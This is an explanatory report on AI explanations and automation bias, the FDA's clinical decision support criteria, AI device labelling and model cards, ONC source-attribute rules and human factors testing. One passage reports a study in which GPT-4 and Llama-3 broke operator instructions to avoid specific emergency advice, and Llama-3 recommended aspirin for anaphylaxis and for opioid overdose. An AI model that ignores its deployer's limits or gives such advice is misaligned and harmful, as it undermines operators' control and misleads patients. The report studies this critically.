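Defenders of explanations can object that someone judging beer reviews for a few dollars has little reason to study the explanations and lacks the knowledge to notice when one is odd. Some evidence supports this objection. Participants in the maze experiments overrelied on AI less when correct answers paid more, and automation bias was weaker in studies of experts doing their own work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers also benefited less from AI than other participants.

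The objection does not account for the failure of explanations in Jabbour's study, where clinicians judged a condition they treat. Bansal and colleagues also paid an accuracy bonus that participants could not earn by copying the AI. Experiments can also overstate how much explanations help. Participants in the maze and apartment studies practised with the AI beforehand and received feedback on their mistakes. A recruiter with two hundred applications has less time for each explanation and may never learn that he rejected a good applicant.

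None of these experiments followed professionals over months of real work. With experience, professionals might learn which explanations indicate that the advice may be wrong, or they might stop reading explanations. Until someone tests this, a provider that wants to count explanations as a safeguard should have to show that they help its own users reject wrong advice from its system.

### What explanations can do for developers and applicants

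Even when explanations fail to help an overseer with a single case, they have other uses, such as debugging. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a doctor who used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. A developer who can see what a model has learned can find such a flaw before any doctor uses the model.

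Unlike an overseer, developers can examine thousands of cases at once, with the correct answers available and no patients or applicants waiting. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends checking whether features such as age, race or gender have too much influence across a whole model, and comparing what drives its right and wrong predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined their own model's formula in this way, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit the flaw. Participants looking at the same formula failed to correct for it.

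Explanations can also help affected people contest a decision. If an employer tells a job applicant that an unexplained three-year gap in her work history counted against her, she can check that reason more easily than the recruiter can, because she already knows why she stopped working. She can explain the gap in one sentence, and she has a strong motive to read what the employer sends her. The experiments on overreliance provide little evidence about this use, since their participants were judging other people's cases or solving puzzles.

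According to the argument from dignity, someone who loses a job opportunity is owed reasons because she is a person who can understand and answer them, even if the reasons never change the result. This argument does not depend on accuracy, so no experiment on overreliance could refute it. It supports a duty to give the applicant reasons, but it cannot show that an overseer who sees the same reasons will catch mistakes.

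These uses also call for different explanations. An explanation meant to help someone verify an answer needs good evidence, and Fok and Weld argue that it hardly matters whether it describes how the AI reached that answer. For debugging, contestation and dignity, the explanation has to describe this accurately. For example, a language model could write the recruiter a well-sourced case for rejecting the applicant, citing skills she lacks, when the label was actually based on her career break. The recruiter could check every statement, but the applicant would still not know what to contest.

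## The FDA's independent-review test for clinical decision support software

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether clinicians can see the reasons for its recommendations. Clinical decision support software helps health professionals choose tests, diagnoses or treatments, for example by suggesting drugs or warning that two prescriptions interact. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation. One condition of the exemption is that a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this condition partly as a protection against automation bias.

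### Four criteria for leaving device regulation

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, found in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. The FDA divides it into four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
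2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

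The FDA explains these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a nonbinding guidance document. In the current version, the FDA (2026) treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses the repeated readings is therefore a device. Software that advises patients is also a device, because it fails the third criterion.

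The requirements for medical devices listed in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* include premarket review, labelling, registration and a quality system. Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from these requirements, so the fourth criterion gives developers a reason to make their software transparent. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must meet transparency requirements in addition to the Act's other requirements. The American approach makes sense if clinicians' ability to check each recommendation reduces the need for a regulator to check the product first.

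In two of the FDA's examples, whether a tool counts as a device depends on what it discloses. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank authorised treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels. The FDA does not consider it a device. The depression tool leaves out the full reports, the best-matching studies and considerations such as the label warnings, and the FDA considers it a device because of these omissions. Its developer could avoid device regulation by adding the missing information, without making the rankings more accurate.

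### What a clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling provide the information in this table. The examples are invented for a tool that lists cholesterol-lowering drugs at routine appointments.

| Subject | What the FDA recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, professional user and patients | For family doctors treating adults with high cholesterol |
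| Inputs | The information needed, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | A cholesterol test from the last three months, age, diagnoses and current drugs |
| Method | The general approach behind the recommendations | The tool compares the patient's record with the criteria in a named guideline |
| Data | Enough detail to judge whether the data represent the clinician's own patients | The trials behind the guideline included few people over 80 |
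| Validation and limits | Results of clinical studies, including groups with untested or very variable performance | The tool agreed with specialists in 930 of 1,000 cases, none of them pregnant |
| This patient | Relevant details, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected data | The patient meets two of the guideline's criteria, but the record has no recent liver test |

The FDA wants plain language even when an algorithm is complex or proprietary. Developers may take a different approach if it also enables independent review, and some may need usability testing to check whether it does.

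The last row is the most useful for a particular patient. A doctor can learn from the validation results that the tool disagrees with specialists in 7% of cases. If she also knows that a liver test is missing, she can see why the tool might be wrong in this case. In the experiments on explanations, people rejected more wrong advice mainly when the explanation made the advice easier to check.

The FDA also requires more than general facts about a model. In another of its examples, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The tool is not for urgent decisions and doctors have time to study its basis, but it still fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that most influenced the recommendations. The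 criterion does not rule out machine learning, which the FDA lists among the methods a developer might describe. But a developer of an opaque model would need some way to show what drove each recommendation.

### From the 2022 guidance to the January 2026 revision

The first final guidance, issued in September 2022, was much stricter about the third criterion. It excluded software that gave a single specific recommendation, a risk score for a disease, or support for a time-critical decision (FDA, 2022). The FDA reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when they see only one than when they see several options, and that urgent decisions leave too little time to consider other information.

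Industry objected that Congress had imposed no such limits. According to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson argued that the rule on time-critical decisions went beyond the statute and restricted both developers and physicians. The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The agency rejected the petition in January 2025, then loosened some of the same positions a year later without asking for public comment, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Stranger Things* (National Law Review, 2026).

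The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 text with the corrected one.

| Feature | 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
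| A risk score | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA has deleted this statement and lists some longer-term risk scores among the software it will not enforce against |
| Support for a time-critical decision | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4, and the FDA's examples still mention urgency when software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

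Under the FDA's text, software that gives a single recommendation remains a device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce the requirements for it. Law firms have described this policy differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes such software as potentially "non-device", while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read the text as leaving it a device and point out that the FDA can withdraw its leniency later. A developer that relies on the policy therefore has less security than one whose product meets all four criteria.

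Software for urgent decisions was a device before the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, and it still is. The law firm Covington writes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but in 2022 the FDA already held that time-critical software failed the fourth criterion, because a clinician was unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The revision also moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, where the FDA now considers both how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. The law firm Polsinelli noted in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) that the 6 January text still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The corrected version of 29 January deleted leftover references of this kind.

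Polsinelli and Covington both note that the FDA's policy on single recommendations does not explain how to decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but several antibiotics are acceptable for many infections. If the software wrongly presents one drug as the only choice, the doctor sees nothing that prompts her to consider another.

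In 2022 the FDA said automation bias was more likely when software gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It has since deleted that passage without citing new evidence. The old rule also had a drawback, as Covington points out, because it seemed to require a list of options even when good practice allowed only one. Adding inferior treatments might make a list look more open to judgement while giving clinicians more ways to choose badly.

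The FDA's evidence on automation bias is also thin. Cooley criticises the agency for citing only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. Later experiments with radiologists and other doctors give better evidence that the bias occurs in medicine, but studies conflict on whether time pressure makes it worse. The rule on urgent software does not depend on time pressure worsening the bias, because even a sceptical clinician cannot independently review a recommendation without time to do so.

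### A drug suggestion and a deterioration alert

Suppose the cholesterol tool suggests three drugs at a routine appointment. It shows the guideline with its date, the patient's test results, the criteria they meet and a note that a liver test is missing. It uses ordinary records, advises a doctor and leaves her time to check its suggestions. It should meet all four criteria, so its developer can sell it without FDA review. If it named only one drug, it would fail the third criterion. The FDA would still not enforce device requirements if that drug was the only clinically appropriate choice.

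Suppose a hospital buys an opaque model that reads patients' hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements and alerts a nurse when someone is likely to deteriorate. The nurse sees the alert but no reason for it. The software in a very similar FDA example fails the first two criteria because hourly measurements form a pattern. It also fails the third or fourth because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision.

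The tool would still be a device if the developer replaced the opaque model with a simple points score that the nurse could read at a glance, because the alert would be too urgent to meet the fourth criterion. Replacing the hourly measurements with occasional laboratory results might let the tool meet the first two criteria, but it would then resemble the FDA's example of a sepsis alarm, which is also a device. The tool is still allowed if the developer meets the device requirements, which are reasonable when the nurse has little chance to catch an error herself.

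It is unclear when the FDA considers a decision time-critical. The agency will not enforce device requirements against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but a tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. The FDA does not say how it would treat a prediction for the next week or month. It also considers a decision time-critical when software predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, even though a doctor might have days to act. A developer could try to gain the exemption by describing an alert as information for the next ward round, but nurses might still respond to it immediately.

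### Whether clinicians use the chance to review

The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, so a developer can meet it by making review possible, even if busy doctors rarely look at the basis for a recommendation. Epstein Becker Green suggests that the FDA now accepts some single recommendations because the professional must still review them and decide whether they suit the patient. But the FDA does not recommend that developers measure how often professionals carry out this review or how many wrong recommendations they catch.

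How often doctors check the basis for a tool's suggestions could greatly affect how many errors they catch. Suppose the cholesterol tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. Doctors who check every time and recognise four errors in five will catch 40. If equally skilled doctors check only three times in ten, they will catch 12 and follow the other 38. The tool has the same legal status in both cases. When a doctor doesn't check a recommendation, the exemption has removed the FDA's review without the doctor's review to replace it.

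In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically reported considering a diagnosis themselves before using a language model to check or challenge it. This order should make them less likely to defer to the model, since people defer more to advice they see before forming a view. But the trainees were describing their own behaviour, which nobody observed. In the earlier experiment, where a language model provided sources, most participants never opened one, although they were members of the public and not responsible for patients.

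Reading the basis for a recommendation may not be enough either. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians saw what had influenced a biased model and still followed it. A cited guideline offers better protection because a doctor can compare its criteria with the patient's record, and might notice that the tool has counted a diagnosis the patient no longer has. A summary of validation results would not reveal that mistake.

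The fourth criterion also does little to prevent errors of omission, which the FDA includes in its definition of automation bias. The agency's examples of exempt software include tools that warn of dangerous drug interactions. If such a tool misses an interaction, the doctor has no recommendation to review and may take the lack of a warning to mean that the drugs are safe together. Developers can reduce this risk by stating which interactions the tool does not cover and when its sources were last updated, but the doctor has to remember these limits without a reminder on the screen.

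### Language models that give device-like advice

The four criteria suit software with a fixed function better than a language model, which can respond to a routine question and an emergency in the same conversation. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that would make clinical software count as a medical device.

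The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) reports a test of the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. The researchers told each model to support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and to avoid specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in emergencies. They then asked about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as sepsis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran five clinical scenarios five times on each model, which gave 25 responses from each model to each type of request.

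| Request | GPT-4 responses with device-like advice | Llama-3 responses with device-like advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

The preventive-care row counts final responses. Llama-3 first produced device-like advice in four of its 25 answers, then replaced it with a refusal.

The preprint describes all the advice as clinically appropriate, but its selected examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. The study shows that a written instruction did not reliably keep these models within the limits of exempt software. It does not show that the models harmed anyone or that refusing would have been safer, since a person facing an emergency might be better off with good advice than with a refusal. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow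 such instructions better.

The experiment mainly tested the third criterion as the FDA interpreted it in 2022, since the models were not instructed to show the basis for their advice. Under the 2026 guidance, a single suggestion might fall under the new enforcement policy, but emergency advice would still fail the fourth criterion. The exemption also depends on intended purpose, so a model's output alone does not determine its legal status. Weissman and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to suggesting a need for regulation if language models are formally deployed for clinical use.

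The preprint proposes either technical limits on what models can output or a new route to authorisation for general-purpose decision support. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test whether a tool with so many uses is safe and effective. The 2026 revision does not solve this problem. Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address how medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. A chatbot could cite a guideline for a doctor to check, but its fluent account of its own reasoning is a poor basis for independent review because it may not describe how the chatbot reached its answer.

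### The case for a lighter rule

FDA Commissioner Martin Makary said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A lighter rule lets more products reach clinics sooner, without premarket review (McDermott Will & Schulte, *FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). Delay harms patients if a tool would have prevented mistakes in the meantime. Strict rules can also make tools less useful. According to Polsinelli, former commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others warned that developers might limit what their products could do to avoid the uncertainty of device regulation.

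This argument is strongest for tools that apply accepted guidelines to ordinary records. A doctor can check their suggestions in a minute or two, and the FDA would add little by reviewing every guideline that is turned into software. The new advice to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first should also make checking easier. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now expects less detailed disclosures, which they welcome for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. But the developer will often decide what is most relevant, and may prefer to display a weak validation result less prominently.

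The case is weaker for risk scores. When a tool reports that a patient has a 12% risk of a cardiovascular event, the doctor can check that it used the right blood pressure, but she cannot tell from the patient's record whether the true risk is 12% or 25%. She has to trust the developer's validation, which no outside body has to examine before the tool goes on sale. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA's earlier approach to low-risk software was too cautious, but they also ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they warn that poorly validated risk scores could endanger patients.

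Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can bring exempt software back under device regulation if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. In making the finding, it must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for a recommendation. But the duty to report injuries applies to makers of devices, so evidence that doctors are following an exempt tool's mistakes may be slow to reach the FDA.

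## Labelling and transparency guidance for AI medical devices

A hospital alert that predicts which patients will deteriorate is a medical device in the United States, partly because nurses have no time to review the basis for its predictions. Its manufacturer must therefore meet the FDA's device requirements, including those on labelling. US law defines labelling as the label on a product and any written or graphic material that comes with it. A prescription device's labelling must enable a licensed practitioner to use the device safely and for its intended purposes.

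The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to supply information on a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. From August 2028, many AI devices sold in the EU will also need the instructions for use that the AI Act requires. Regulators have added advice specific to AI, most of it voluntary.

### Six questions about transparency

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued joint principles on informing people about devices that use machine learning. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* arranges them under six questions. The examples in the table apply them to the deterioration alert.

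| Question | The regulators' answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the information? | People who use the device, receive care with it or make decisions about it | The nurse, the patient and the hospital's purchasing committee |
| Why? | To use the device safely, weigh its benefits and risks, and detect errors, bias or declining performance | The hospital notices that alerts have become less accurate since it changed its monitors |
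| What? | Purpose, place in the workflow, performance, risks, limitations, gaps in the data and, when available, the model's logic | The test included few patients on dialysis |
| Where? | Throughout the user interface, which includes screens, alarms, training and packaging | A note beside the alert as well as a page in the manual |
| When? | When people need it, such as before a purchase, after an update or at a risky step | The note appears only when oxygen readings are missing |
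| How? | By designing for the users, with suitable detail and the most important information first | Nurses try out the note before the product goes on sale |

The answers to "where" and "when" go beyond a duty to write a good manual. A note about missing readings gives the nurse information about the specific alert in front of her, which a general statement of accuracy cannot do. A similar message also helped people in the apartment-pricing experiment.

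The regulators also hope transparency will build trust and encourage hospitals to adopt useful devices. Those goals can conflict with catching errors, since a nurse who trusts the alert more may respond to more false alerts. The principles are not binding. They recommend describing a model's logic only when it is available and easy to understand, so a manufacturer with an opaque model can follow them without explaining individual alerts.

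### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific. It covers what manufacturers should submit when they ask to market an AI device, including its labelling. The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device uses AI and explain what data the model needs, what its output means and how far the device automates the task. The labelling should also describe the data used to develop the model, all known limitations and the device's performance, with confidence intervals and results for important groups of patients, hospital sites and types of equipment.

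Some of the recommendations deal with problems that arise only after a hospital installs the device. For example, the hospital's records and the manufacturer's data may both have a field called "sex", but one may contain sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. Hospitals can also adjust the threshold at which some devices raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients but usually causes more false alarms, so the FDA wants users to be able to see which setting is active. Without this information, a nurse who moved between two hospitals with different settings could trust the same alert too much in one of them.

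The FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it, including when a device performs poorly for a particular group. For example, if an alert for patient deterioration missed half of the dialysis patients who deteriorated, disclosing this in the manual might not make the alert acceptable for dialysis patients. The agency also warns that poorly designed explanations and visualisations can seriously mislead users, so manufacturers should test them. When manufacturers rely on information to control a risk, the FDA wants evidence, such as usability tests, that users can find and apply that information.

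The guidance is still a draft, marked "not for implementation". The FDA listed finalising it as a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made it a top priority on 1 October 2026 for the following twelve months. The FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### The example model card

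The draft includes an optional format for this information called a model card, a short structured summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. The FDA gives a completed example for fictional software that screens patients for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, using a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG). The manufacturer has tested it on 25,000 patients, and the card reports the following results:

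- sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags: 84%
- specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears: 83%
- positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 55.3%
- negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who do not have it: 95.4%

The card also warns that the software's performance is uncertain for patients under 40 because they made up only 10% of the test, though that is still 2,500 people. The longer public summary around the card reports a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3% of the test, or about 75 people. If one in five of them had the disease, as in the whole test, this figure is based on about 15 patients. The example has placeholders instead of confidence intervals for such groups because its data are invented. In a real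 summary, a very wide interval would show readers how imprecise the figure is.

The FDA says research has found that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, and that appropriate transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. It cites no studies for either claim. Even if both are correct, neither shows that people make better decisions with the device.

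### A sensitivity figure without the prevalence

An accurate figure on a label can also mislead if the label omits how common the condition is. Suppose the label of the deterioration alert gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. A nurse might take this to mean that nine alerts in ten are right. The actual proportion depends on the prevalence, the share of patients who are going to deteriorate. With *p* for the prevalence, the chance that an alert is right is

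(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table shows what happens in a high-dependency unit where 10% of patients deteriorate and on an ordinary ward where 1% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | High-dependency unit (10%) | Ordinary ward (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 50% | 8% |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 1 |
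| Chance that a patient without an alert will deteriorate | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Alerts from the same device, with the same label, are right about half the time in the unit and one time in twelve on the ward. A nurse on the ward who expects nine alerts in ten to be right will rely on them too much at first. After dozens of false alarms, she may start to ignore them, which is the "disuse" that Parasuraman and Riley described in aviation. The lack of an alert, however, is more reassuring on the ward than in the unit.

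The FDA's model card has a similar gap. Its results include the positive predictive value of 55.3%, which is more useful to a doctor than sensitivity alone, but not the prevalence used to calculate it. The public summary gives that prevalence as 20% and explains in plain language that among 1,000 patients the software would correctly flag about 168 and wrongly flag about 136. If only 2% of a clinic's patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 9% of the flagged patients would have it. Below a prevalence of about 17%, most positive results would be false.

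Such a difference is likely in practice. Every patient in the fictional test had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, within 30 days of the ECG. Doctors usually order that scan because they suspect a problem, so the disease would probably be more common among these patients than among people screened without symptoms. The card recommends the software for places where cardiac imaging may not be available. Its confidence interval for the positive predictive value is narrow, from 54.1% to 56.4%, but reflects only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients. It does not account for the disease being rarer in some clinics.

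The draft's list of performance measures for labelling includes counts of true and false results but not the prevalence of the disease among the test patients, which a reader could calculate from those counts. A manufacturer could help doctors more by writing: "One in five patients in our test had the disease, and 55 of every 100 positive results were right. Where one in 50 patients has it, about nine of every 100 positive results would be right."

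### What public summaries disclose

Most summaries contain much less than the FDA's example. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth disclosed complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. Only 16.7% of the devices reported a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how the manufacturer may update the model.

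A 2025 audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographic data for the patients in their tests, and 91.3% had no reported bias assessment. When manufacturers assessed bias, they mostly looked at sex and age, and often left out race, body mass index and skin tone. Reporting on bias improved after 2020.

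These audits measure what the public can read, which may be less than what the FDA or a customer sees. The 2025 audit acknowledges that the summaries may omit information that manufacturers gave the FDA. Manufacturers may also leave out trade secrets. Most of the devices authorised in 2024 used the 510(k) route, in which the FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The summary has to explain the basis for that decision, which is different from telling a hospital how well the device would work on its patients.

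Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, hypothesize that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give readers few ways to assess the device, though this still needs testing. The model-card example shows how this could happen. The card gives the type of neural network and the sampling rate of the ECG, but its results don't show how common the disease was.

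A label can also include only evidence that has been collected. A 2026 review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and found only three that had been tested on patient outcomes. It relied on automated searches of the medical literature and on trial registrations linked from FDA summaries, so it may have missed some studies. But three is so few that, for nearly all of these devices, doctors could probably learn from even a complete label only how accurate the device is, and not whether patients fare better when doctors use it.

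### Source attributes in health records software

The United States had a disclosure rule for predictive tools in electronic health records that was stricter than the FDA's draft. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies records software. Certification is voluntary, but according to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

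ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to describe the predictive tools they supplied with certified software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support decisions. The definition applies whether or not the tool is a medical device.

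Developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool and manage its risks. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024 and states that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, by clicking through to more detail, or by following a link.

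The aim was to let users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. That is a lot to expect of a doctor between appointments. She might learn from the description that the developer had tested a readmission score on patients younger than hers, but she would need her own hospital's data to find out whether the score was less accurate for her patients.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls the AI "model card". According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC justified the change by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter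 about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared source attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It was less sweeping than the proposal and removed only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that it still eliminated the model cards. Nonalgorithmic adds that it also removes the risk-management duty. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion. It was published on 28 October, and under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect 60 days later and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the source attributes remain required until at least late December.

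The FDA's labelling requirements will still cover tools that are devices, such as sepsis alerts. Developers of exempt software will still have to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations. A predictive tool that is neither a device nor a source of clinical recommendations, such as one that predicts missed appointments, will no longer be subject to the federal disclosure requirement that came with certification.

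### Whether clinicians read the labels

ONC was right that nobody had demonstrated the clinical value of source attributes, but that does not show the labels were useless. The requirement had applied for only about a year when ONC proposed removing it, and there appears to be no published experiment on whether clinicians find such labels, understand them or make better decisions with them.

A hospital committee can use a model card to choose a sepsis alert, much as shoppers use a nutrition label to choose a product. The card may therefore be useful even if busy clinicians don't read it. The committee has weeks rather than seconds, can compare competing products and can ask a statistician what the figures would mean at the hospital's own prevalence. It could then tell nurses, for example, that about one in twelve alerts on their ward is right. A study that tested only whether nurses opened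 the full card would miss this benefit.

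## Human factors testing of AI interfaces before approval

In human factors testing, also known as usability testing, a manufacturer watches people use a medical device before it goes on sale, to find mistakes that the design leads them to make. For example, it might watch how nurses respond to a deterioration alert. Duties to inform or warn users are mostly based on the assumption that people will use what they learn. Manufacturers can test whether they do, at least for the tasks they choose to include.

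### Finding the critical tasks

The main American text on the process is the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised it in August 2026, but the changes mostly concern terminology and documentation. The core expectations are the same, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

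The manufacturer first describes the users, where they will work and the interface, which includes alarms, labels, manuals and training. The users of a deterioration alert might include experienced ward nurses, agency nurses on their first shift and the technicians who set its threshold. They might work on a noisy ward at night, with other alarms sounding.

The manufacturer then works out what could go wrong at each step and how badly it could hurt someone. The FDA gives severity more weight than probability, because error rates are very hard to predict before anyone has watched people do the tasks. A task is "critical" if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care.

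Responding to an alert is clearly a critical task. Checking on a patient who looks ill when no alert has sounded matters just as much, but the manufacturer might leave it off its list of critical tasks. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revised guidance defines a task as one or more interactions with the device, and a nurse who relies on the absence of an alert may not be interacting with it. The manufacturer could therefore miss errors of omission in its analysis.

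While the design is still changing, the manufacturer runs small "formative" tests. Participants, some of whom may be the company's own employees, may think aloud as they use a rough mock-up. If three nurses misread a score of 62 as a 62% chance of deterioration, the designers can change the display cheaply.

The FDA's preferred remedy for a user's mistake is to change the design so that the mistake cannot happen. It ranks protective measures, such as automatic alerts, second. It ranks written warnings and training last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual to hand. The EU AI Act's requirements to provide instructions for use and to keep overseers aware of automation bias rely heavily on these weaker remedies.

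### The validation test

When the design is final, the manufacturer runs a validation test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Ward nurses and the technicians who set the threshold would count as separate groups, since they perform different tasks. Participants perform every critical task in realistic conditions, including any distractions that could affect how they use the device. They may no longer think aloud, because people do not do so at work. The manual is available if it would be in real use, but nobody tells participants to read it. Participants receive training similar to what real users would get, and the test follows an hour to several days later.

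Testers watch what participants do, ask questions to assess knowledge they can't observe, and interview participants afterwards to help find the cause of each failure. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. The interviews show that the options on the screen confused them and two other participants who made no mistake. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again.

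A manufacturer that proposes to fix a serious failure with a clearer manual or more training must provide data showing that the change works. Article 13 of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

The FDA accepts some remaining failures. In one example, people testing a blood glucose meter read the warning about infection but still do not disinfect their finger, because "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept this risk because further redesign is unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. A manufacturer might make the same argument about overreliance on AI, but it would have to show that it could not practicably reduce that overreliance further.

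The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a very similar process. Under the current text, the IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), a device is presumed acceptably safe to use if its manufacturer follows the process, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. According to Emergo by UL, a 2020 amendment requires manufacturers to define correct use for each hazardous scenario in the final test. For an AI device, this means deciding in advance what a nurse should do when an alert is wrong.

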